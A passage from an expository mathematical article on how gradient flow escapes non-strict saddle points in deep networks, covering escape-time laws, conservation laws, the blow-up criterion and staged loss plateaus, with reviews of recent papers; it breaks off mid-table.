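From any positive start, x shrinks towards zero like 1/(3t). A start drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] therefore converges to the saddle with probability one half, so the claim that almost every start escapes is false here. Negative starts escape, but slowly. Moving from −δ to −r takes (1/3)(1/δ − 1/r) units of time, which is 332 for δ = 0.001 and r = 0.3. The same move takes 5.7 units at a quadratic saddle with γ = 1.

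Extra dimensions do not necessarily help gradient flow escape a non-strict saddle. On the loss x³ + ½y², every trajectory that starts with x ≥ 0, which is half the plane, converges to the saddle at the origin. The loss x³ − 3xy² also has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where its Hessian is zero, but almost every trajectory escapes it. In polar coordinates this loss is r³cos 3φ, and its flow keeps r³sin 3φ constant. A trajectory can reach the origin only if this constant is zero, and the flow then runs inward only along the three rays at 0°, 120° and 240°. The theorem for strict saddles therefore has no counterpart that covers all non-strict saddles, and each result about them needs a further condition on the loss.

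Guarantees for noisy methods do not rule out ending at a non-strict saddle either. Perturbed gradient descent is guaranteed only to find an ε-second-order stationary point, and every non-strict saddle is one.

### Stability is not the same as being trapped

A critical point is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as we like forever. Absil and Kurdyka (2006) showed in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* that the stable points of gradient flow are exactly the local minima of the loss if the loss is real-analytic, but that this need not hold if the loss is only smooth.

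One of their smooth counterexamples is f(x) = e^(−1/x²) sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0. It takes negative values arbitrarily close to zero, so zero is not a local minimum. But it also has local maxima arbitrarily close to zero on each side, and the flow cannot cross them, so zero is stable. The other counterexample is a function of two variables that is zero at the origin and never negative, so the origin is a local minimum. Its graph has grooves parallel to the x-axis and arbitrarily close to it, and the floor of each groove slopes gently down towards infinity. A trajectory that starts near the origin can enter a groove and drift off to infinity, so the origin is not stable.

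Analytic functions have no such accumulating ridges and grooves. If x* is a local minimum of an analytic loss, the Łojasiewicz inequality bounds the length of the remaining path by a power of how much the loss can still decrease. This length is tiny when the trajectory starts near x*, so the trajectory stays close.

Now suppose x* is not a local minimum. Then some starting points arbitrarily close to x* have a loss below f(x*). If a trajectory from one of these starting points stayed in a small ball around x* forever, it would approach the critical points in the ball. For an analytic loss, all critical points in a small enough ball have the same loss as x*, so the loss along the trajectory would have to rise to f(x*). Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the trajectory must leave the ball, and x* is unstable.

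This covers every saddle of an analytic loss, strict or not, but only concerns starts with a loss below the saddle's. Instability just requires that some starts arbitrarily close to x* escape, so all the others may still converge to x*. For the loss x³, the origin is unstable because negative starts move away from it, yet every positive start converges to it.

The Łojasiewicz inequality also limits how long a start below the saddle can take to leave. Let h be the amount by which the loss lies below f(x*). Since h' = ‖∇f‖² and h^θ ≤ C‖∇f‖, we get h' ≥ h^(2θ)/C². If θ = ½, h grows at least exponentially and the exit time is logarithmic in h(0). If θ > ½, integrating gives

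T ≤ C²h(0)^(−(2θ − 1)) / (2θ − 1).

For x³, we can take θ = 2/3 and C = 1/3. The bound for a start at −δ is then 1/(3δ), which the exact time approaches as r grows. In general, suppose the leading term of the loss has degree k and θ = 1 − 1/k. A start at distance δ, with a typical h(0) of order δ^k, then leaves after a time of order δ^(−(k−2)). This power law appears in deep networks.

### Two weights and three

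The earlier network with two weights in sequence and loss ½(1 − ab)² has a strict saddle with γ = 1 at the origin. If both weights equal u, the flow is u' = u(1 − u²), which is close to u' = u while u is small. Under this approximation, u takes log 50 ≈ 3.9 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5.

With three weights, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and its Hessian at the origin is zero. If the weights start equal, they stay equal under gradient flow, and their common value u follows u' = u²(1 − u³). This is close to u' = u² when u is small, so growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes a time of about 1/0.01 − 1/0.5 = 98.

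During the wait in the two-weight network, each doubling of the weights takes the same time, about 0.7 units, whereas in the three-weight network the doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 50 of the 98 units. After 90 units, the weights in the three-weight network have reached 0.1, and the loss has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.499.

For N equal weights in sequence, the early flow is u' = u^(N−1). For N ≥ 3, the time from ε to a threshold ϑ is

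(ε^(−(N−2)) − ϑ^(−(N−2))) / (N − 2).

The threshold barely matters when ε is small, and the starting size matters a great deal:

| Weights in sequence | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | 4,998 | about 500,000 |
| 5 | about 333,000 | about 333 million |

A tenfold smaller start adds 2.3 units of time at a strict saddle. With N weights it multiplies the wait by 10^(N−2).

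Unequal starting weights with abc > 0 escape at least as fast as equal weights with the same product. To leading order, the product h = abc grows at the rate b²c² + a²c² + a²b², which is at least 3h^(4/3) by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Integrating this bound gives a wait of at most h(0)^(−1/3), the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the initial weights.

Starts with abc < 0 have a higher loss than the saddle, so the argument of Absil and Kurdyka does not cover them. Here a conservation law helps. Writing q for abc, the flow gives

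d(a²)/dt = d(b²)/dt = d(c²)/dt = 2q(1 − q),

so the differences a² − b² and b² − c² never change. When q is negative, all three squares shrink at the same rate. The smallest weight reaches zero first and changes sign. Then q is positive and all three grow. The flow gets stuck only if two weights tie for the smallest size, and it converges to the origin only if all three sizes are equal. These starts have zero volume, so almost every start escapes.

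Escape may take a long time, however. From (0.01, 0.01, −0.01), the flow converges to the origin. From (0.01, 0.01, −0.0099), the first two weights shrink to 0.0014 before the third changes sign. The third reaches 0.5 after about 2,100 units of time, compared with 98 when all three weights start positive.

The law holds for any number of weights in sequence, because every squared weight changes at the same rate, 2q(1 − q), where q is the product of all the weights. At every critical point other than a minimum, at least two weights are zero, so a trajectory can converge to such a point only if two weights start with exactly the same absolute value. Adding depth slows gradient flow, but almost no starting point leads to a saddle at any depth, even though the Hessian is zero at every saddle where three or more weights are zero.

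### How many layers are small

If the scalar network above starts at a = b = 0.01 and c = 1, instead of with all weights small, the nearest critical point is (0, 0, 1). The Hessian there has eigenvalues −1, 0 and 1, and the escape takes logarithmic time. If only a is small, the start is not near a critical point, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a is −bc(1 − abc), which is about −1. The escape time therefore depends more on how many layers start small than on the total number of layers.

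*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, by Divit Rawal and Michael DeWeese, proves this for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. The network has L layers and a single output. The activation σ satisfies σ(0) = 0 and σ'(0) > 0, as tanh, GELU and SiLU do. Training follows gradient flow on the squared error, averaged over the input distribution. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at scale one. Let Γ = ‖E[yx]‖ be the length of the average of input x times target y. The time to escape is then of order

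- 1/Γ if r = 1;
- (1/Γ) log(1/ε) if r = 2;
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) if r ≥ 3.

When the r small layers are set to zero, the lowest-order derivative of the loss that can be non-zero is the rth. This is the gradient for r = 1 and the Hessian for r = 2. For r ≥ 3 it is a higher-order derivative, and the Hessian is zero. The total depth L, the width and the activation affect only the constants.

In a linear network, this follows from the scalar calculation and the conservation law, because the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers stays constant and the small layers grow together. Smooth activations break the law, and the proof depends on measuring by how much. Take a single neuron with incoming weight v and outgoing weight w, so that the output is wσ(z) with z = vx. Scaling w scales the output of σ, whereas scaling v scales its argument. If ℓ' is the derivative of the loss with respect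 to the network's output, the flow gives

d(w² − v²)/dt = 2E[ℓ'·w·(zσ'(z) − σ(z))].

The expression zσ'(z) − σ(z) is zero when σ is linear. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³ for small z, which at z = 0.1 is less than 1% of σ(z). Rawal and DeWeese prove the corresponding identity for whole layers and any differentiable loss, and a matrix version that also tracks directions. They then show that the accumulated error stays small until the escape.

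When the layers are nearly balanced, the problem becomes one-dimensional. Near the saddle, each layer's gradient is close to a rank-one matrix, so gradient flow strengthens a single path from input to output. If each small layer amplifies the signal on this path by a factor w, and the other layers together amplify it by κ, then to leading order w' = κΓw^(r−1). Integrating this equation gives the three laws.

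The theorem requires Γ > 0, meaning that the target must correlate with the input. If x is symmetric around zero and y = x², the correlation is zero, and the leading-order analysis gives no escape time. Γ can be small even when each part of the target correlates strongly with the input, because Γ is the length of a vector sum. For two equal features whose directions differ by an angle φ, and inputs with the same variance in every direction, Γ is proportional to cos(φ/2), so escape takes twice as long at 120° as at 0°.

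The second condition is that the network's initial output must correlate positively with the linear part of the target, and the correlation must be as large as typical weights would give. Flipping the signs of all the output weights reverses the sign of this correlation, so half of random starts fail the condition. They resemble the starts with abc < 0, where the weights have to shrink before they can grow.

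Rawal and DeWeese fit the one free constant at a single value of ε for each r from 1 to 6, then predict the escape times at the other values of ε. The predictions agree closely with the medians over 12 random starts. To test Γ, they use 18 different targets and input distributions, fitting the constant C on 17 cases and predicting the remaining one. The prediction C/Γ is off by 0.8% on average. Replacing Γ with the standard deviation of the target's linear part raises the error to 10%, and three measures that leave out the angles between features give errors of 38% to 49%.

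Experiments also test the power law at r = 4, where the escape time divided by ε^(−2) − ϑ^(−2) should be constant. For tanh, GELU and SiLU, this ratio changes by about 1% as ε goes from 0.12ϑ to 0.27ϑ, and by nearly 10% at 0.6ϑ, where ε is no longer small compared with the threshold ϑ. On image data, one measurement with MNIST inputs is enough to predict the escape times for other targets, other scales and CIFAR-10 inputs. The prediction also holds for gradient descent and minibatch SGD.

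The analysis ends with the first escape. It does not cover activations with kinks, such as ReLU, or networks with several outputs, where E[yx] is a matrix and can drive growth along several directions. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the first escape in the ReLU case and finds a bias towards low-rank weight matrices.

### Where the flow goes after the origin

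*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) had earlier described the first escape for linear networks with any number of outputs. In a network with L layers, the first L − 1 derivatives of the loss are zero at the origin.

Whether a random start is near that saddle depends on how the variance of the initial weights scales with the width w of the hidden layers. If the variance is w^(−a) with a < 1, a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. If a > 1, it starts close to a saddle and at a distance of order one from the minima. The long waits described in this section occur when a > 1.

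Jacot and colleagues then fix the width and let the initial scale go to zero. They prove that the flow leaves the origin along the path of a network with only one neuron per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers, so all the weight matrices on this path have rank one. The theorem requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the overall matrix, evaluated at zero, to have a unique largest singular value. The result holds with probability one for L ≤ 3. For deeper networks they prove it only with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

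The argument of Absil and Kurdyka also gives one half. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses the leading change in the loss, so half of all small initializations start below the loss at the origin. Gradient flow from these cannot converge to the origin or to any critical point connected to it, since all of those points have the same loss. A stronger result holds for the origin itself, because gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers constant. This difference is zero at the origin, so only initializations with exactly equal layer norms can converge there. Convergence to the other saddles connected to the origin is harder to rule out.

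After the first escape, Jacot and colleagues conjecture, the flow passes a sequence of saddles at which the matrices have increasing rank. A four-layer network of width 100, trained to recover a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, shows three plateaus.

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, extend the analysis to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. Their result covers L-layer linear networks and networks with activations such as max(0, z)², but not ReLU networks, because the proof needs a Lipschitz gradient.

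The direction of escape now comes from a function that plays the part of the quadratic form uᵀHu. For squared error, it measures how well the network's outputs at weights u correlate with the training labels, and we can call it N(u). While the weights are small, they barely grow but turn towards a critical point w* of N on the unit sphere, where the flow then accelerates. On the ray through w*, the gradient of N at δw* is LN(w*)δ^(L−1) times w*. The length δ of the weights therefore satisfies δ' = LN(w*)δ^(L−1), and the escape time is about

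- log(1/δ)/(2N(w*)) for L = 2;
- δ^(−(L−2))/(L(L − 2)N(w*)) for L > 2.

For the three-weight network, N = abc has its maximum on the unit sphere, 1/(3√3), when the weights are equal. If all weights start at 0.01, the starting point has length δ = 0.01√3 and the formula gives 100, which matches the scalar calculation except for the threshold term.

This requires that the initial direction lead to a strict local maximum w* of N on the sphere, with N(w*) > 0. Kumar and Haupt note that the flow may never escape if N(w*) = 0 or if the growth of N drives the weights back to the origin. They have no result for the case where w* is a critical point but not a maximum, though they expect this to be rare.

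After the escape, the initial scale and most of the initial direction no longer matter. All small starts that lead to the same w* follow nearly the same path, and if that path converges to a saddle, they pass close to it. A loss with two weights makes this concrete:

(x² − 4)² + (y² − 1)².

From a small start x = y = δ, x grows at rate 16 and y at rate 4. The flow comes close to the saddle at (2, 0) after a time of about (1/16) log(1/δ), but y needs about (1/4) log(1/δ) to grow. If δ is small, the flow therefore stays near (2, 0) for a while before it moves on to the minimum at (2, 1).

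In layered networks, the direction w* often has many neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Such a neuron has zero gradient, so its weights stay close to zero until the flow reaches the next saddle. Kumar and Haupt trained a network with 50 hidden neurons and squared activation to match a network of two neurons, and its weights had this sparsity both before they left the origin and at the next saddle.

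The flow also stays near the next saddle for a long time. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, prove this for a flow that starts close enough to a saddle of this kind, and show that the idle neurons' weights meanwhile remain small and again converge in direction. They do not prove what happens after the flow leaves the saddle, and for deeper networks there is still no proof that covers all of training.

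During the first wait, the loss is almost constant, but the network's predictions can change completely, because a classifier chooses the class with the largest output, however small the outputs are. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) proves that, in linear networks trained on classification tasks, accuracy can rise while the outputs and the fall in loss are still vanishingly small. As the fastest direction comes to dominate, the network's matrix approaches rank one. A rank-one matrix gives every input the same vector of class scores, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so it can pick only the class with the highest score or, if the number is negative, the lowest. Accuracy then collapses and recovers only after the escape. For one synthetic task, the paper proves that accuracy rises to 100%, falls to zero and returns to 100%.

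### The blow-up method

The conservation laws that ruled out convergence to the origin hold only for certain networks. Achour and colleagues look for a criterion that depends only on the loss near the saddle. Their method magnifies the neighbourhood of the saddle until a point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue becomes several points whose Hessians have one.

Expand the loss around the saddle as f(x* + v) = f(x*) + P(v) + higher-order terms, where P is the first non-zero term and has degree k. Write v = ru, where r is the distance from the saddle and u is a direction on the unit sphere, and let p be the restriction of P to the sphere. Then P(v) = r^k p(u), and to leading order gradient flow becomes

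r' = −k r^(k−1) p(u), u' = −r^(k−2) ∇p(u).

Both right-hand sides contain the factor r^(k−2), which makes the flow slow near the saddle when k > 2. Dividing it out changes the speed but not the paths, and leaves

r' = −k r p(u), u' = −∇p(u).

These equations make sense at r = 0, where a sphere of directions replaces the point x*. The flow on this sphere is the gradient flow of p restricted to the sphere, so its rest points are the critical points z of that restriction. At each z, the linearised flow has eigenvalue −kp(z) in the r direction, and its eigenvalues along the sphere are minus those of the Hessian of the restricted p.

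A trajectory that converges to the saddle must have r → 0, so it must approach a rest point with p(z) ≥ 0. If the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue there, the rest point repels along the sphere, and the centre-stable manifold theorem shows that only a set of starting points of measure zero can approach it. Achour and colleagues call a saddle *weakly strict* if the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue at every critical point with p(z) ≥ 0. They call it *tamed* if the critical points of p are also isolated, which ensures that a trajectory settles on one of them. They prove that, for any set of tamed, weakly strict saddles, the starting points from which gradient flow converges to the set have measure zero, even if the saddles form a continuum.

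An analysis of networks has to allow for a singular Hessian. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), no critical point of a deep linear network is isolated, so the Hessian is singular at every critical point.

The criterion sorts the examples as it should:

| Loss | Critical points of p with p ≥ 0 | Weakly strict? | Starts that converge to the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
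| x³ | u = 1, with no direction to move in | No | A half-line, half of all starts |
| x³ + ½y² | Include minima of p with p = 0 | No | A half-plane |
| x³ − 3xy² | Three maxima | Yes | Three rays |
| ½(1 − abc)² | Four maxima and six saddles | Yes | Four half-lines |

At a strict saddle, P is ½uᵀHu, the critical points of p are the unit eigenvectors of H, and the criterion always holds. A strict saddle is tamed only when the eigenvalues of H are distinct, but the classical theorem also covers strict saddles with repeated eigenvalues.

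For the three-weight loss, the four maxima of p are the directions where a, b and c have equal absolute values and abc < 0, and the six saddles lie along the axes. The critical points of the loss near the origin all lie on the axes, and all of them except the origin are strict saddles whose Hessians have three distinct eigenvalues. The theorem therefore covers every critical point near the origin, and its conclusion agrees with the result from the conservation law.

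Achour and colleagues also state that the origin of a linear network is weakly strict at every depth if XYᵀ ≠ 0, where X holds the training inputs and Y the targets, but this is false for four scalar weights in sequence. Their proof shows that the Hessian of p has a trace of zero or less at each critical point with p ≥ 0, so it has a negative eigenvalue unless it is zero, which the proof does not rule out. For the loss ½(1 − abcd)², the first non-constant term is p = −abcd. Near the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) this is about −bcd, so p, its gradient and its Hessian all vanish there. The saddle is therefore not weakly strict, and the blow-up theorem does not apply to it. Gradient flow still avoids it from almost every starting point, because of the conservation law.

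So the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. If the three-weight network is given a fourth weight that has no effect on the output, the other three weights evolve exactly as before, but p and its Hessian vanish along the new direction, so the criterion can fail. The cone argument for strict saddles still works when such weights are added.

The taming condition fails even more often, because rotating the hidden neurons of a linear network and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the loss unchanged. So if the hidden layers have at least two neurons, then at the origin the critical points of p with p ≠ 0 come in continuous families. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without the taming condition, for an analytic loss and a compact connected set of weakly strict saddles. A proof would extend the result to many saddles of wide linear networks, but not to saddles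 where p has a critical point with no curvature at all, such as the origin for four scalar weights. The natural next step is to apply the blow-up again at that critical point, but their theorem does not include this.

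## What saddle escape guarantees about training, and what it does not

From almost every starting point, gradient flow does not converge to a strict saddle, but this alone does not guarantee that it reaches a global minimum. Suppose every trajectory converges to a critical point, and every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. Then almost every trajectory converges to a local minimum. If every local minimum is also global, almost every trajectory converges to a global minimum.

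Each loss in the next table has one variable and violates only one of these conditions:

| Loss | Condition that fails | Starts that miss the global minimum | Loss they end with | Global minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x² − 1)e^(−x) | Every trajectory converges | x > 2.41, which move right for ever | 0 in the limit | −1.25 |
| 3x⁴ − 4x³ | Every saddle is strict | x ≤ 0, which end at the saddle at 0 | 0 | −1 |
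| ¼x⁴ − ½x² + 0.1x | Every local minimum is global | x > 0.10, which end at x ≈ 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

In all three cases a whole half-line of starts fails, so drawing the start at random does not help.

### When trajectories converge

On the loss (x² − 1)e^(−x), the failing trajectories run off to infinity. This cannot happen if the loss grows without limit in every direction, because the flow never raises the loss. Weight decay, which adds a penalty μ‖x‖² to a non-negative loss, ensures such growth, and μ‖x(t)‖² never exceeds the starting value of the penalized loss. Without weight decay, classification losses can drive the weights to infinity even when training succeeds. For a single weight w with loss log(1 + e^(−w)), w grows like log t under the flow and the loss tends to zero. This loss has no critical points, so saddle escape does not explain the success.

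Bounded trajectories can also fail to converge. Take a loss that is zero outside the unit disc and, in polar coordinates (r, φ) inside it, equals

f = e^(−1/(1−r²)) [1 − a(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))], where a(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴).

Substituting the spiral φ = 1/(1 − r²) into the flow equations confirms that it is a path of the flow. As r approaches 1, the angle φ grows without limit, so the trajectory keeps circling and approaches a ring of critical points without converging to any of them. The avoidance theorem does not rule out the same behaviour around a ring of strict saddles.

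The loss above has derivatives of every order at the ring, but it is not analytic there. For an analytic loss, the Łojasiewicz inequality |f(x) − c|^θ ≤ C‖∇f(x)‖ rules out trajectories that spiral forever without converging. It also limits how slowly the flow can converge, because the difference h between the loss and its limit satisfies h' ≤ −h^(2θ)/C². If θ = ½, h decays at least as fast as e^(−t/C²). If θ > ½, the inequality only guarantees decay at the rate t^(−1/(2θ−1)). At the minimum of x⁴, θ = ¾ and the loss decays like 1/t². A proof of convergence for a general analytic loss therefore supplies no rate, since nobody knows θ and C in advance.

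### Problems that meet every condition

The best rank-one approximation of a matrix is a case where the whole argument fits in a paragraph. Let M be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > … > 0 and unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, and minimise

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖².

The gradient is ‖x‖²x − Mx, so the critical points are the origin and the points ±√λᵢ vᵢ. The Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M. Its curvature along v₁ is −λ₁ at the origin and λᵢ − λ₁ at ±√λᵢ vᵢ, and both are negative for i ≥ 2. The only other critical points, ±√λ₁ v₁, are global minima. The loss is a polynomial that grows in every direction, so every trajectory converges. Gradient flow therefore finds the best approximation from almost every starting point.

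Lee and colleagues list harder problems in which every saddle is strict: low-rank matrix factorisation, phase retrieval, a fourth-order tensor decomposition and some forms of dictionary learning, which represents signals as sparse combinations of learned components. The proofs typically need assumptions about the data, such as enough random measurements. In many such settings, every local minimum is about as good as a global one. In a phase retrieval experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, gradient descent from 100 random starts always reached a local minimum as good as the one found by a method that uses the Hessian and needs more computation. They also note that the strictness assumption is hard to drop, because finding a descent direction at a critical point with a singular Hessian is NP-hard in general.

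A linear network with one hidden layer also meets every condition. Suppose the network multiplies its input by AB and has at least as many hidden neurons as outputs. Its loss is ½‖AB − M‖², which is the squared error when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With R = AB − M, a critical point satisfies AᵀR = 0 and RBᵀ = 0.

- If the columns of A are linearly independent, A is square and invertible. Then R = 0 and the loss is zero.
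- Otherwise some unit vector h satisfies Ah = 0. If R ≠ 0, choose unit vectors u and v with s = uᵀRv > 0. Change A by τuhᵀ and B by −τc·hvᵀ, for a small τ and a constant c. The loss changes by τ²(½‖hᵀB‖² − cs), up to higher-order terms, and this is negative once c is large enough.

Every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Trajectories stay bounded because the flow keeps AᵀA − BBᵀ constant and the decreasing loss bounds AB. The loss therefore goes to zero from almost every starting point.

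This argument fails with a third layer. The term −cs then also contains the remaining weight matrix, which is zero at the origin, so the saddle there is non-strict. Deep linear networks have no bad local minima, but they don't satisfy the strictness condition.

For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, the condition on local minima is harder to meet. It holds for two ReLU neurons learning from a teacher of the same size, though the kinks require special treatment, but in the experiments with 17 neurons, many runs ended at bad local minima. No general theorem covers the networks used in practice. Very wide networks with large enough starting weights can reach low loss without having to escape a saddle, because the loss is approximately convex in the region that gradient descent crosses, as *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* explains.

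### A recent proof that uses the whole argument

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to a nonlinear network in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. The task is to combine two elements of a finite group, a set with an operation such as addition modulo p. The network has one hidden layer with squared activation and trains on every pair of elements.

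Each neuron has three weight vectors, one for each input and one for the output, and training holds their lengths fixed, which keeps the trajectories bounded. While the network's outputs are small, the directions of these vectors approximately follow a gradient flow independent of the other neurons. He and colleagues classify the equilibria of this flow. At the desired equilibria, the neuron uses a single irreducible representation of the group, which for addition modulo p is a wave of a single frequency. They prove that every other equilibrium is either a strict saddle or attracts only a measure-zero set of starting points. They extend the avoidance theorem to gradient flow on curved spaces and conclude that with probability one every neuron settles on a single representation.

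This result describes what each neuron learns under the approximate flow as time goes to infinity. It does not describe the network's final loss. For abelian groups, He and colleagues also prove that convergence is exponentially fast.

### Staged loss curves

If training passes near saddles, the loss curve should have plateaus separated by drops. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a reason to expect saddles in any network that is wider than it needs to be. If we copy one hidden neuron at a critical point of a narrow network and split the original's outgoing weight between the two in any proportion, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. So the best solution with one neuron also gives a critical point of every wider network, and under mild conditions that point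 is a saddle.

Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network, including ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. Each paused at a solution that a single hidden unit could express, then moved to a solution with two. In linear networks, the components of the target grow at different rates, set by the singular values of the matrix that correlates inputs with outputs. They used three singular values in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓, scaled to sum to 1. Components that start at 0.001 then need roughly 12.7, 25.3 and 38.0 units of time to reach full size, so the loss falls in three steps. If the singular values are equal, all three components reach full size at about 20.7 and only the initial plateau remains. The simulations agreed with this prediction.

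In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in transformers, an attention head that starts slightly larger than the others can gain a large lead, because early growth roughly follows v' = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the larger reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the other is still at 0.083. With more heads, the largest starting values are closer together, which should shorten the plateaus. In the simulations, adding heads did shorten them, whereas adding neurons to a linear network had little effect.

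Two-layer tanh networks are an exception. When their initial weights are small, they develop rank-one weights, but the nonlinearity then pushes the weights away from the one-neuron solutions, so the network need not approach the next saddle. When the initial weights are large and random, all of these networks generally learn without stages.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) predicts when the loss drops, using an approximation that alternates between two phases. During a plateau, each neuron still near zero independently turns towards the direction that correlates best with the remaining error. When one neuron has grown to order one, all the large neurons together minimise the loss, which drops to a new level. The paper proves that this approximation matches gradient flow in a simple linear model as the initial weights shrink to zero, but the general case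 remains unproved.

An experiment tested the approximation on addition modulo 20, using a network of 18 neurons with squared activation. Each number was a shifted copy of one pattern made of three cosines, whose Fourier coefficients had sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the cosines in that order, and its output closely followed the prediction. The predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero, so the last cosine accounts for about 5% of the initial loss. The lower bound on the wait before each cosine is learned grows like one over the cube of its coefficient, so for neurons of a given size, halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times as long.

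The experiments in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* come closer to practice. A six-layer ReLU network, trained from small initial weights on images of handwritten digits, passed through two distinct loss plateaus. After the first, every weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network. The first escape direction can also have rank above one. For a dataset of eight points on a circle, the same paper constructs a rank-two escape direction with speed 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best rank-one direction. Wider networks escaped along the faster direction more often.

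Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, ran the broadest test. They divided the network's output by a constant D before computing the loss and varied D from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. With a large D, the weights have to grow a lot to fit the targets, which has the same effect as a small initialisation. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on image data with plain SGD, using fresh data at every step.

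With D well above 1, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. These steps appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Even while the loss barely moved, the features in the last hidden layer became steadily better aligned with the image classes.

### Negative curvature in trained networks

A loss curve does not show the Hessian's eigenvalues, so several groups have measured them directly. The closest match to the theory comes from *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which tracks a network through a plateau. On the plateau, the smallest eigenvalue was about −0.005 and the largest about 2.8. After convergence, the smallest was about 0.0001. Changing the batch size or the number of iterations in the estimate did not change these signs.

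With these numbers, escape is slow. Plain gradient descent is stable along the sharpest direction only for step sizes up to 2/2.8 ≈ 0.71. At that step size, the unstable component grows by 0.36% per step, so it takes about 1,900 steps to grow a thousandfold.

Negative eigenvalues this small are hard to tell from zero. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its size exceeds 0.1% of the largest, because large networks have a large cluster of eigenvalues that numerical methods cannot distinguish from zero. The eigenvalue on the plateau above is 0.18% of the largest, just above that cutoff.

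Negative curvature often persists into late training. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computes exact Hessians for a network of 386 weights after training on handwritten digits. Most eigenvalues were close to zero or slightly negative, and the largest was about 6. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) fine-tunes a language model through small added matrices and examines curvature within a 24-dimensional subspace. Balanced training data left no negative eigenvalues at the end, while two other data selections left 3.0 and 4.3 on average over three runs. By contrast, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) finds that in networks that learn to solve differential equations, the most negative eigenvalue starts with a magnitude of 10 to 100 and decays to about zero.

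For large language models, measurements have established negative curvature but not a saddle. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining. They are small relative to the largest positive eigenvalue, but under the quadratic approximation they would make training diverge at any step size. Training remains stable in practice, so the curvature must change along the path before the instability develops. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) finds very large negative eigenvalues in an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. That estimate uses only ten iterations and short passages from a public text collection, and the paper calls the result only indicative. A saddle also requires a gradient of zero, and nothing suggests that the gradient was zero at that model's parameters.

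### Do plateaus come from saddles?

Write g for the gradient at the current point. Differentiating f' = −‖g‖² once more gives

f'' = 2gᵀ∇²f g.

The fall in loss speeds up only where the curvature along the gradient is negative. A plateau that ends in a sudden drop therefore proves that there was negative curvature on the path, at least when the steps are small. This pattern also rules out a long valley with weak upward curvature as the explanation, because there the loss falls ever more slowly.

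Negative curvature on the path does not prove a saddle is nearby. For example, the loss 1/(1 + e^(−x)) falls from 1 to 0 as x decreases and has no critical point, yet the flow from x = 10 takes about 22,000 units of time to reach the drop in loss. Saturated neurons, whose outputs barely respond to their inputs, can delay a network's training in this way. Noise can also produce a plateau. At a constant step size, the loss levels off when the random errors in the gradient balance the progress from each step, and it drops when the step size is reduced.

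The best evidence that saddles cause plateaus comes from networks with small initial weights. Their plateaus lengthen by the predicted amount as the initial weights shrink, and the weights on the plateau match the solution of a narrower network. Saturation would not explain either fact. Zhang and colleagues have not shown that the critical points they describe are the only ones. If they were, the network would behave like a narrower one on every plateau.

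The case is weaker for networks with ordinary initial weights. Atanasov and colleagues found that plateaus shrink as D falls, but they reported the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, not the negative ones. Their staircases in vision transformers resemble those in the theory but do not locate a critical point.

### What a finite training budget changes

The avoidance theorem is about the limit of infinite time, but training stops when the budget runs out. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* concludes that any component of the target that has not emerged by then is missing from the final model.

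Suppose a network has to learn two independent features, with targets 1 and 0.5, and that each has its own chain of equal weights. The next table gives the time at which the weights reach 0.5:

| Weights per chain | Initial weight | Target 1 | Target 0.5 | Learned by time 100 |
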